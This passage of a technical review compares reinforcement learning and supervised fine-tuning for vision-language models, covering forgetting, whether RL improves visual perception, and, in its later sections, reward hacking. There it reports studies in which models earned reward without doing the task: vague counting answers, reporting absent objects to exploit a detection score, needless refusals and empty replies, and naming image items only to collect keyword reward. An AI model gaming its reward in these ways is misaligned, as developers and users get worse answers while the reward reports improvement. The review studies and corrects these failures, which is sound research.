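Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reasoning was improbable under the original model, and improbable tokens produce the largest updates under the SFT loss. Text from another source contains more of these tokens, so training on it changes the model more, which can affect other tasks. This also fits the earlier disagreement over SFT before RL, in which solutions from the same model family helped and those from DeepSeek-R1 hurt.

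In experiments on text, Chen, Razin and colleagues likewise attribute RL's lower forgetting to training on the model's own outputs, rather than to the KL penalty or the way RL computes advantages. They add that approximately on-policy data, which is more efficient to collect, may be enough.

Joshi and colleagues found that SFT on answers the model didn't write can also retain old skills, so on-policy data isn't necessary for retention, though it may still help with harder tasks. They compared SFT with self-distillation, a form of on-policy training without a reward, in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that has the reference answer in its prompt. With both methods tuned for retention, SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while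 self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the loss was limited to three points, SFT could gain only 7.3 on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation.

### Staying close to the starting model

Another explanation is that RL changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that many policies would solve a new task, and that RL on fresh samples tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model. This seems plausible because RL can only strengthen answers the model already gives.

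The explicit KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. When Lai and colleagues removed it, final accuracy on their seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable and needed several restarts, and the POPE score with written-out reasoning fell from 88.5% to 74.2%.

Luo and colleagues explain why it gives so little protection to earlier tasks. The penalty limits changes in the model's answers to the new task's questions, while forgetting is a change in its answers to the old ones. They prove that

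$$\text{drop in average reward on the old task} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies, measured on the old task. With a right-or-wrong reward and 200-token answers, guaranteeing a drop of at most 10 points would require $D$ to be no more than 0.0001. The bound is too loose to set a useful limit in practice, but it does identify the questions on which developers should measure the divergence.

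Lai and colleagues make a different version of the small-change argument. They estimate that the harm an RL update does to earlier tasks is about the harm from an SFT update times the variance of the reward. For a right-or-wrong reward, that variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, so it is never more than a quarter. But harm in their measure grows with the square of the update, so halving SFT's learning rate would also cut its harm to a quarter. Their derivation also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance whenever the rewards differ, so it can't explain why GRPO forgot so little.

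The total distance the weights move is also a poor predictor of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured it in several ways and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Which weights move seems to matter more. Luo and colleagues added a penalty to GSPO for moving the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks, and final accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.3%. Penalising changes to an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%.

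The remaining explanation is that a model forgets little if its answers on old tasks change little. This nearly restates the result and doesn't explain what keeps those answers stable. In robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy RL was not enough by itself to limit forgetting, and that a large pretrained model and LoRA were also critical.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

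Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that RL's advantage comes from unintentional data filtering, since under GRPO the model learns almost nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. They had Qwen2.5-VL answer each training question eight times and labelled the question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise.

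They first ran SFT on equal-sized subsets of easy, medium and hard examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, raised accuracy on similar photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings and other renditions, fell from 57.3% to 43.3%. Medium examples gave the same gain on photographs and slightly improved accuracy on renditions. Easy examples produced little gain but did not reduce accuracy.

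They then compared GRPO on the full training set with SFT on the same set and on filtered versions of it. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and Ref-L4 and Lisa test whether the model can locate an object from a description unlike those in training.

| Training (7B model) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
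| Starting point | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Filtering closes the gap on average. (The paper prints 62.1 for the last average, but the four scores average 61.1.) GRPO still kept its lead on Lisa at both model sizes and on Ref-L4 for the 3-billion-parameter model. When Lu and colleagues trained all of that smaller model's weights instead of using LoRA, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0% for filtered SFT and 35.0% for ordinary SFT.

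GRPO's average is also only 0.4 points above the starting point, and on ImageNet-R every method made the 7B model worse. Much of the measured advantage in generalisation is therefore a smaller loss in performance rather than a gain.

The results suggest that the benefit comes from dropping hard examples, since easy ones do no harm. This differs slightly from Lu and colleagues' initial explanation, which was that the benefit comes from concentrating on examples of medium difficulty. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the ImageNet training set, and including even 5% lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points.

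This explanation also overlaps with the one about the model's own answers. In the classification task, the filter keeps an example only if the model gave its exact label at least once in eight tries, so filtered SFT trains only on answers the model already produces. This makes it close to on-policy training, although a person wrote the labels.

Results on mathematics and science problems with written-out reasoning help distinguish the two explanations. For the 7B model, SFT on solutions to medium-difficulty problems from a larger model, GLM-4.5, averaged 55.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for SFT on the model's own correct solutions and 53.1% for GRPO. These results suggest that solutions from a good teacher model can help more than solutions in familiar wording, provided the problems are not too hard for the model being trained.

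### Which claims survive

Four separate VLM studies, including one designed to show that RL forgets, provide good evidence that RL forgets less than SFT at common settings. RL also seems to tolerate a wider range of settings, which matters to developers who can't test every ability they want the model to keep. However, RL does forget when the tasks are unfamiliar, and SFT can retain old skills with a low learning rate or suitable data.

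Generalisation to new rules is less settled. Lu and colleagues' counter-evidence concerns new kinds of image and description, whereas Chu and colleagues' largest drop in performance came when a familiar task had new instructions. A low learning rate alone may not prevent this drop. *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* identifies a distinct kind of forgetting when familiar images come with unfamiliar text. A similar situation arises in the card game when the cards stay the same but their values change. Repeating the game with SFT at a low learning rate, filtered examples and several different rules in the training prompts would show how much of RL's advantage remains.

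## Does the model learn to see better, or only to answer better?

A VLM can get better at answering questions about images in three ways. Its encoder can supply better features, or its language model can extract more information from the same features, and both of these count as seeing better. The model can also improve only its answering, by getting better at calculating, formatting and guessing without making better use of the image.

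RL can improve both seeing and answering, and which one improves seems to depend on the training questions. On popular geometry problems, half or more of the gain remains when every training image is blank. When the questions can't be answered without the image, RL teaches the model to find things in it, even if the model's vision encoder never changes.

### Testing the encoder on its own

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* that RL improves vision itself. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) They joined SigLIP2 image encoders to Qwen2.5 language models and trained them with SFT on 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy of each model with more SFT and another with DPO, using the same 20,000 images and questions. The SFT copy learned to imitate the preferred answers, while DPO also used the rejected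 ones. Both methods could change every weight, including the encoder's.

With a 3-billion-parameter language model and the SigLIP2-L/16 encoder, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on questions about text and charts. It scored 2.4 points higher on vision-centric questions, such as judging distances, but only 0.3 points higher on questions that rely on knowledge. The gap is largest on the questions that depend most on the picture, as we would expect if DPO improved the model's vision.

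Better answering could explain part of the gain, though. About 60% of the text-and-chart gain comes from one of four benchmarks, ChartQA. The team also repeated the comparison with a slightly larger encoder, keeping only preferred answers under 30 words, which look more like ordinary SFT data. The text-and-chart gap fell from 3.3 points to 0.1, while the vision-centric gap stayed at 2.2.

Every answer passes through the language model, so answer accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Song and colleagues therefore detached the encoder and projector, froze them, and trained a simple classifier to name the object in ImageNet photographs from their output:

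$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \left(w_c^\top v + b_c\right)$$

Here $v$ is the feature vector for the picture, $\hat{c}$ is the predicted category, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the only weights that the new training changes. This classifier, called a linear probe, doesn't use the language model, so better reasoning, formatting or guessing cannot raise the score, and a difference between two encoders must come from their features. The probe was right 50.5% of the time with the encoder's features after DPO and 48.5% of the time with its features after SFT. In a second test, a small network labelled each patch of a picture with what it showed, and scored 30.9% with the DPO features and 30.2% with the SFT features.

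They also moved the trained encoders into new VLMs and kept them frozen. The new VLMs averaged 52.4% on 16 benchmarks with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6% with an encoder trained with SFT twice, and 55.6% with one trained with SFT and then DPO. The encoder trained with DPO still did better after the move, but SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the original encoder.

DPO may help because two answers to the same question often differ in a single claim about the picture. Song and colleagues mapped which parts of an image received the largest corrections during training. For a question about curtains, DPO concentrated its corrections on the relevant area, while SFT scattered them. For requests to describe a whole photograph, both methods spread their corrections across the image.

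A smaller experiment with GRPO gave similar results. After 1,500 updates to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder trained with GRPO scored 53.9% on the ImageNet test and the one trained with SFT scored 52.0%. The team also compared the published LLaVA-RLHF model, trained with PPO, with an SFT version. The PPO model scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts even though its encoder had been kept frozen, so a gain of that size on chart questions is weak evidence of a better encoder.

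### Training without the pictures

Blind training is a control in which researchers remove the training images or replace them with a uniform canvas. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Same Reward, Different Skills* on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 GRPO updates with its encoder frozen, using the real diagrams in some runs and grey canvases in others. The scores below are averages over three runs of each kind.

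| Images during RL | Accuracy with real test diagrams | Accuracy with grey test canvases |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Grey canvases | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% |

Training on grey canvases produced 52% of the gain that training on real diagrams did, and training with no image produced 57%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, grey canvases produced 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%), based on one run with grey canvases and one with real diagrams.

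One explanation is that the model was only learning to state its answers in a form the grading software could read. Ye and colleagues checked this using only the 497 of 601 questions that the untrained model already answered readably. Blind training still produced just over half of the gain.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, independently found the same effect. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with blank images or with diagrams from other problems, accuracy on normal test questions rose in both cases. In some of their experiments, training on corrupted inputs matched or beat normal training. Their explanation is that a model reasoning about an imagined diagram sometimes reaches the right answer, and the reward then strengthens any sound reasoning in the text that led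 to that answer.

This can happen often when questions give much of the answer away. To measure how much, Ye and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the image after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

On multiple-choice questions from MathVerse, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with images and 39.4% without them, while guessing would score 26.0%. It therefore kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept only 27%. Much of the gain that GRPO added to Yu and colleagues' strongest SFT model came from MathVerse, so that gain need not reflect better vision.

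### Needing an image is different from learning from one

The model trained on grey canvases scored 29.9% with real test diagrams and 10.4% without them. It clearly needed the diagrams, though it had received none during RL. Training could therefore have improved its reasoning, and so its answers to questions with diagrams, without teaching it anything about reading them.

Removing the test images measures how much a trained model depends on them. To find out whether RL taught it anything through images, researchers have to change the training images and keep the test images the same:

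$$\tau_{\text{vis}} = a_{\text{real-trained}} - a_{\text{grey-trained}}$$

Both accuracies are measured with real test images after the same number of updates. In the table above, the model trained on real diagrams loses about 30 points when the test diagrams are removed, but $\tau_{\text{vis}}$ is only about 11 points. Many papers report only the drop from removing test images, which cannot show that RL improved vision.

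### One moved point

To find out which visual skills RL changes, Ye and colleagues built counterfactual pairs, in which two images share a question but differ in one fact that changes the right answer. In one pair, each image plots eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point is K8 in both images, but it moves from $(-1,-1)$ in the first to $(6,-1)$ in the second, so the answer changes from −1 to 6.

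For most of these tests, a model gets credit only if it answers both images correctly. With $N$ pairs, its score is

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 for a right answer to each image of pair $j$ and 0 for a wrong one. Always answering −1 would be right for one of the K8 images and still score zero on the pair.

The researchers can also vary how much help the question gives. They can name K8 and mark it with an arrow, name it without the arrow, or describe it only as the lowest point. The model just has to read a position when the arrow is there, but it first has to work out which point the question is about when the name is missing.

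On a separate set of such pairs, ordinary training on Geometry3K mostly improved reading. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 14.3 points at reading marked values after training on real diagrams, and 13.8 points after training on grey canvases. On pairs that named a point without marking it, the model's score rose 1.8 points after training on real diagrams, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and fell 2.8 points after training on grey canvases.

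This got worse with longer training. Ye and colleagues ran two 400-update runs with real diagrams and a trainable encoder. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy on the named-point pairs started at 45.5%, rose slightly, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%. The geometry score alone would not have revealed this loss. These runs also used a different reward and a less filtered set of questions than the shorter runs, so the length of training may not be the only cause.

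The three shorter blind runs, trained on grey canvases, each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the original model had solved. All three failed 39 of the same pairs, and they almost always gave the same wrong answer. In 14 cases they answered 1 when the right answer was −1, which looks more like trouble with minus signs than trouble finding the point. Models trained on real diagrams made many of the same mistakes. Since the encoder was frozen in all of these runs, RL must have changed how the language model answers.

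### When the reward requires looking

Ye and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate of a point described only by its position relative to the others, and half asked for the label of such a point. Before this training, the model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly without the images. The team used ordinary GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and formatting, and kept the encoder and projector frozen.

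On new plots with 20 points, more than in any training image, the model's accuracy at finding the described point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 updates and 87.5% after 100. This score counts each image separately. With grey test canvases, accuracy was zero.

Training on grey canvases no longer helped. After 30 updates, four such runs averaged 3 points below the untrained model when tested with real plots, while four runs with real training images averaged 32 points above it. However, the models trained on grey canvases were right so rarely that they had almost no reward to learn from, so they may have failed for lack of reward as much as for lack of images.

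To address this problem, a third set of runs gave the models the real plots along with a written description of each, from which they could often work out the answer. By update 30 they were earning as much reward as the models without descriptions, with at least 97% of their training answers correct. But when tested on plots alone, they had gained only 12 points, compared with 32 for matching runs without descriptions. Since the rewards were equal, having the easier option of answering from the text seems to have reduced what the models learned about the plots.

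The new skill carried over to some other tasks. Accuracy on the named-point pairs, which the team had built before the training questions, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Accuracy in reading values from tables and from plots with marked points rose by about five percentage points at most. After 30 updates of training only on plots, accuracy on ordinary questions about images had fallen from 50.9% to 41.9%, mainly because the model did worse on multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the gain on 20-point plots.

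Results are more modest on visual tasks other than coordinate plots. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual skills that depend little on language, reports that RL with verifiable rewards on similar tasks raised a Qwen3-VL model's score by 4.8 points from 13.1%.

### Better use of the same features

Because the encoder and projector are frozen, the gains on the plots must come from a change in how the language model uses the visual tokens.

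Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, looked for such a change inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained the model with GRPO on four tasks, including FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. At 11 points during training, they fitted small classifiers to count the holes from the model's internal vectors. Classifiers using the vision encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% accurate, while those using a middle layer of the language model improved from 80.6% to 91.7%.

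The model's accuracy on questions about the game images also rose, by up to about 11 points across the four tasks. SFT on expert play did not raise it. During RL, the relative weight of image tokens in the language model's attention rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether this mattered, Zhang, Liao and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the attention to the image in the untrained model's later layers, which reproduced part of the gain. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar shift in attention across several training recipes, but no steady improvement in separate tests of vision.

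The classifier results also show that testing an encoder on its own can miss information it captures. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, classifiers counted the boxes correctly only 21% to 24% of the time from the encoder's output, but 48% of the time from a middle layer of the language model, even before RL. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the information must have been in the encoder's output in a form the classifiers couldn't use. By the same reasoning, the higher ImageNet scores that Song and colleagues report show that DPO made visual information easier to extract, but not necessarily that the encoder captured more of it.

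### Why the two main studies can both be right

Song and colleagues compare RL with SFT, while Ye and colleagues compare training with and without images. RL can improve an encoder more than SFT does even if most of RL's gain on geometry does not come from the encoder. Ye and colleagues froze the encoder in nearly all their runs, so their results provide little evidence about whether RL can improve one.

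Song and colleagues report no blind-training control, so it is unclear how much of their 4.2-point gain on text and charts came from the training images. The earlier *mDPO* experiment is a reason for caution, because DPO worked about as well without images as with them on a hallucination test. Song and colleagues' encoder tests are more convincing, because it is hard to see how training on blank images would make features better at distinguishing real photographs.

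Differences in the training tasks may explain why GRPO with a trainable encoder improved visual features in Song and colleagues' experiment but lowered accuracy on named points in Ye and colleagues' long runs. Song and colleagues used the VLM-R1 set-up, which trains a model to draw boxes around objects, so the reward depends directly on where the objects are. Ye and colleagues used Geometry3K, where the reward depends only on the final answer, which a model can sometimes work out from the text alone. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same model on each task, with the encoder frozen in some runs and trainable in others.

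### Penalising answers that ignore the order of a video

Instead of changing the questions, developers can change the reward. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a form of GRPO on questions about videos. For each question, the model answered once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. If it was right the first time and gave the same answer again, the reward fell by a penalty $\lambda$:

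$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda\, a\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{shuffled}} = \hat{y}_{\text{original}}]$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for correct formatting, and the last factor is 1 if the two answers match. Xu treats a high rate of matching answers as a sign of a visual shortcut, where the model answers without using the video properly.

Without the penalty, the share of matching answers on held-out questions rose from about 76% to 91%, mostly between updates 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. With $\lambda = 1$, the share rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. With $\lambda = 2$, it settled at 48%.

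| Penalty $\lambda$ | Matching answers | Correct on the original | Correct and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu added it for 50 updates at different stages of the run that had started without it. Matching answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the jump, but remained between 78% and 88% when it began afterward. If this holds for other models, developers should discourage shortcuts from the start.

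Xu interprets the fall in accuracy as the loss of correct answers that the model had reached without watching the video. The reward formula suggests a less favourable explanation. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong, well-formatted answer earns 0.1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for answering such questions incorrectly. Many of them may be valid visual questions, because shuffling leaves every frame intact, and the colour of a car, for example, is visible in a single frame.

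The share of answers that were correct and changed after the shuffle (the second-to-last column of the table minus the last) rose from 4% to 14% and then 17%, so the model may have learned to use the order of events on some questions. But it lost far more correct answers that didn't depend on order. The study shows that a penalty can control this behaviour in one model, though it is less clear whether the model learned to watch better.

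### Training perception before reasoning

Developers can also train perception separately from reasoning. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) proposes RL in two stages, first on visual understanding and then on reasoning. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages: perception, reasoning about text, and reasoning about images.

For the perception stage, a language model wrote questions from detailed captions of photographs. The team kept a question only if a VLM answered it wrongly from the photograph but correctly from the caption, and applied this filter with two VLMs. This selects questions that are hard because of the picture rather than the reasoning. It also removes questions that the two VLMs guessed correctly, though a model may still be able to guess some of the remaining answers.

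One study compared GRPO in three stages with GRPO on all the data mixed. It also tried replacing GRPO with SFT on captions in the perception stage only. The scores are averages over four visual math benchmarks and four that mainly test perception.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: perception | Qwen3-VL-8B: mathematics | Qwen3-VL-8B: perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 76.3 | 45.2 | 79.2 |
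| GRPO, all data mixed | 40.7 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 79.7 |
| SFT on captions, then two GRPO stages | 37.0 | 75.7 | 51.1 | 79.2 |
| GRPO in all three stages | 42.3 | 77.2 | 51.1 | 80.4 |

Training in stages beat mixing the data by about 1.5 points on mathematics and about one point on perception. Averaged over three runs of the newer model, staged training kept its advantage on 14 of 15 benchmarks. Using SFT for the perception stage eliminated the entire mathematics gain on the older model. On the newer model, it made no difference to mathematics but lowered perception scores by 1.2 points. The SFT version learned from whole captions instead of the filtered questions, so the training data may explain part of this difference.

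Most of the gain in mathematics comes from the two reasoning stages. On We-Math, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6.0 points from those stages alone and 7.4 with perception training added. The order of the stages mattered less than the title suggests. Swapping perception and text reasoning changed little, although running the three stages in reverse cut the older model's mathematics score to 37.7%.

The team also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for perception errors in the newer model's answers to 3,044 mathematics questions. It flagged 857 answers before training, 805 after training on mixed data and 781 after training in stages. The two training methods differ by only 24 answers, and Haiku's verdicts differed from human ones in 7 of the 40 cases the team checked by hand.

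A larger problem with the comparison between staged and mixed training is that Wu and colleagues trained the encoder throughout the staged runs but froze it in the mixed runs. Song and colleagues' tests suggest that RL can improve an encoder, so some of the benefit credited to the stages may come from training the encoder. Running both schedules with the encoder frozen, and both with it trainable, would separate the two effects. Repeating the perception stage with blank images would then show how much of that stage's benefit comes from the photographs.

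## What happens when the reward can be earned without doing the task?

RL strengthens any behavior that earns reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the intended task better, and it can leave a VLM worse than the SFT model it started from. In the most detailed experiments on VLMs so far, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a reward that checked only whether it answered or refused did worse than its SFT baseline in 55% of comparisons. When the reward also compared the answer with a reference, that share fell to 26%.

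### Why images make reward hacking easier

Checking a claim about a photograph requires examining the photograph. People are too slow to do this for every answer in an RL run, and large VLMs are expensive, so many automatic rewards use only the text. A rule can confirm that an answer contains "Houston", but not that the model read the name on the sign in the photograph.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two open VLMs, describes a model in pilot runs that was supposed to count objects but, after more than 500 updates, answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some reward models built on language models gave this a high score. They also accepted "a velocity very close to the speed of light" as the answer to a question about relativity.

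Even a reward model that receives the image may hardly use it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets. The models ranked 91.4% of new pairs from their own training dataset correctly on average, and removing the images lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. On pairs from the other two datasets, accuracy fell to 68.1%. One dataset, POVID, creates its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, which often adds descriptions irrelevant to the question. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but as low as 47.8% on another dataset, which is below chance. A policy could raise its score from such a reward model by avoiding irrelevant descriptions, without becoming more accurate.

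Li, Wen and colleagues raised accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5% by training a text-only reward model alongside the main one and giving more weight to the pairs the text-only model got wrong. The new reward model ranks pairs more accurately, but this doesn't establish that it would be harder for a policy to exploit.

Checking only the final answer creates a different problem because it misses invented details in the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured a similar problem in text-only experiments on explaining the decisions of executable rules. A verifier that checked only outcomes did no better than chance, picking the less faithful of two explanations 50.4% of the time.

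### Reporting objects that aren't there

Even a reward that checks the image can have a loophole. *VLM-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw boxes around the objects on a list, some of which were absent from the picture. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score. The scoring software ignored any category that didn't appear in the picture's labels, so the model wasn't penalized for reporting absent objects and learned to report everything on the list.

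The team fixed this by multiplying the reward by

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

Under the corrected reward, a model that draws eight boxes when there are two objects keeps only a quarter of its score. On a test that counted all 80 categories, the untrained model scored 14.2, the SFT model 18.5, the model trained with the flawed reward 11.8 and the model trained with the corrected reward 21.1. Whether RL scored above or below SFT therefore depended on one factor in the reward.

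*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes related tricks, such as shrinking a bounding box to a single pixel or stretching it over the whole image.

### Answering or refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task in which the model receives an image and a request and must either help or refuse. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on 2,439 examples, 88% of them harmless requests with helpful answers. GRPO then continued from that checkpoint on 649 requests that were clearly harmless or clearly risky, using one of three rewards:

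| Reward | Risky request: refuse / answer | Harmless request: refuse / answer | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | +3 / −3 | −1.5 / +1.5 | None |
| Answer-aware | +1 / −1.25 | −0.75 / +0.5 | Up to +3 for using words from a reference answer |
| Evidence-aware | +1 / −1.25 | −0.75 / +0.5 | The same, plus up to 0.75 for naming things on a list of the image's contents, minus up to 1.6 for unsupported words |

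All three also subtract 0.01 per word and penalise heavy repetition. Yao and colleagues describe the outcome-only reward as scoring only the structure of the output, but it also uses the risk label. It detects refusals from stock phrases such as "I cannot" and ignores what an answer says about the image.

This reward favours refusing when the model is unsure. If a request has a probability $p$ of being risky, the average advantage of refusing over answering is

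$$6p - 3(1-p) = 9p - 3$$

so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is above one third. The cost per word lowers that threshold. For an 8-word refusal and a 100-word answer, it falls to 23%. And when the model does answer, a short, empty remark earns more than a full and useful reply.

### Separating RL's damage from the SFT model's mistakes

A larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged responses to 320 new requests. It received the image, the risk label and a reference answer, and marked a response as hacking if, for example, it ignored the request, refused needlessly or used a stock phrase. The hacking rate is the share of the RL model's responses marked as hacking.

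A high hacking rate doesn't show that RL caused the failures, because the SFT model may have failed on the same requests. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a newly rewarded failure rate, which covers only the requests where the training reward $r$ scores the RL model's response above the SFT model's:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Suppose the judge marks 30 of 100 responses as hacking, and 24 of those 30 answer the 40 requests where the reward went up. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 60%, compared with 10% for the other 60 requests. Failures left over from SFT would probably be spread more evenly, so the difference suggests that RL was reinforcing them.

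The measure is incomplete because it doesn't check whether the SFT response also failed. Yao and colleagues address this by comparing the two responses directly, with the judge scoring each from 0 to 10.

### What each reward produced

These are the hacking rates on clear-cut requests:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
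| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but the outcome-only reward still made the 32B model worse than its SFT baseline in 54.9% of comparisons and lowered its average score by 0.64 points out of 10. For the 2B and 32B models, the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards.

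The gap between 18.3% and 54.9% shows that at least a third of the 32B model's responses got worse without counting as hacking. The per-word penalty may explain some of this. Once all the sampled responses to a harmless request are answers rather than refusals, they earn nearly the same outcome-only reward and differ mainly in length. Because GRPO rescales rewards, even that small difference produces a full-sized update towards shorter answers. Comparing answer lengths before and after RL would test this explanation.

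The answer-aware reward raised the average score at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. It still made 26.4% of responses worse at 32B and 35% to 42% worse at the smaller sizes. Its rewards for refusing and answering imply almost the same threshold as before, 36% instead of 33%, so most of the improvement probably came from the comparison with a reference answer.

Adding ambiguous requests to both training and testing increased hacking. The 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. But the rate also rose under the answer-aware reward, which gives more points for answering, so part of the increase may be due to harder test questions.

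### Naming objects as evidence

The evidence-aware reward was meant to make the model use the image. It compares the response with a list of the image's contents, which averages 19 items. Naming 4 items from a list of 16 adds 0.375 points, while the extra length subtracts only 0.04, whether or not those items are relevant to the request. The model can therefore earn reward by mentioning visual evidence that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

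The hacking rate was 2 to 3 points higher with this reward than with the answer-aware one at all four model sizes. On 320 requests, a gap of 2.2 points is only seven responses, so the evidence of harm is weak for any one model, though the gap was always in the same direction. With ambiguous requests, the 2B model's gap was larger (36.7% against 30.6%). The keyword check doesn't seem to have helped.

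Yao and colleagues also tried a better check on a separate set of chart questions. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether the image supported each response, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but they changed the task as well as the verifier. The same model also did the final judging, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that particular judge.

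The final judge in all these experiments was a model from the same family as the models it graded, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. Human ratings of a few hundred response pairs would show how large any effect is.

### A reward for one fixed sentence

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points to the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point to other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 to everything else, regardless of the request. The test shows how quickly different algorithms learn to maximize a bad reward, though no developer would use this one. RLOO, one of the three algorithms they tested, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

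| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B to 8B models |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67% at 2B, falling to 46% at 8B |

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO was also the slowest of the three algorithms to raise the reward at 2B, so its hacking rate may be lower partly because it had learned less by the end of the run. It may also learn slowly when the reward is reliable.

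### Using a tool without using the result

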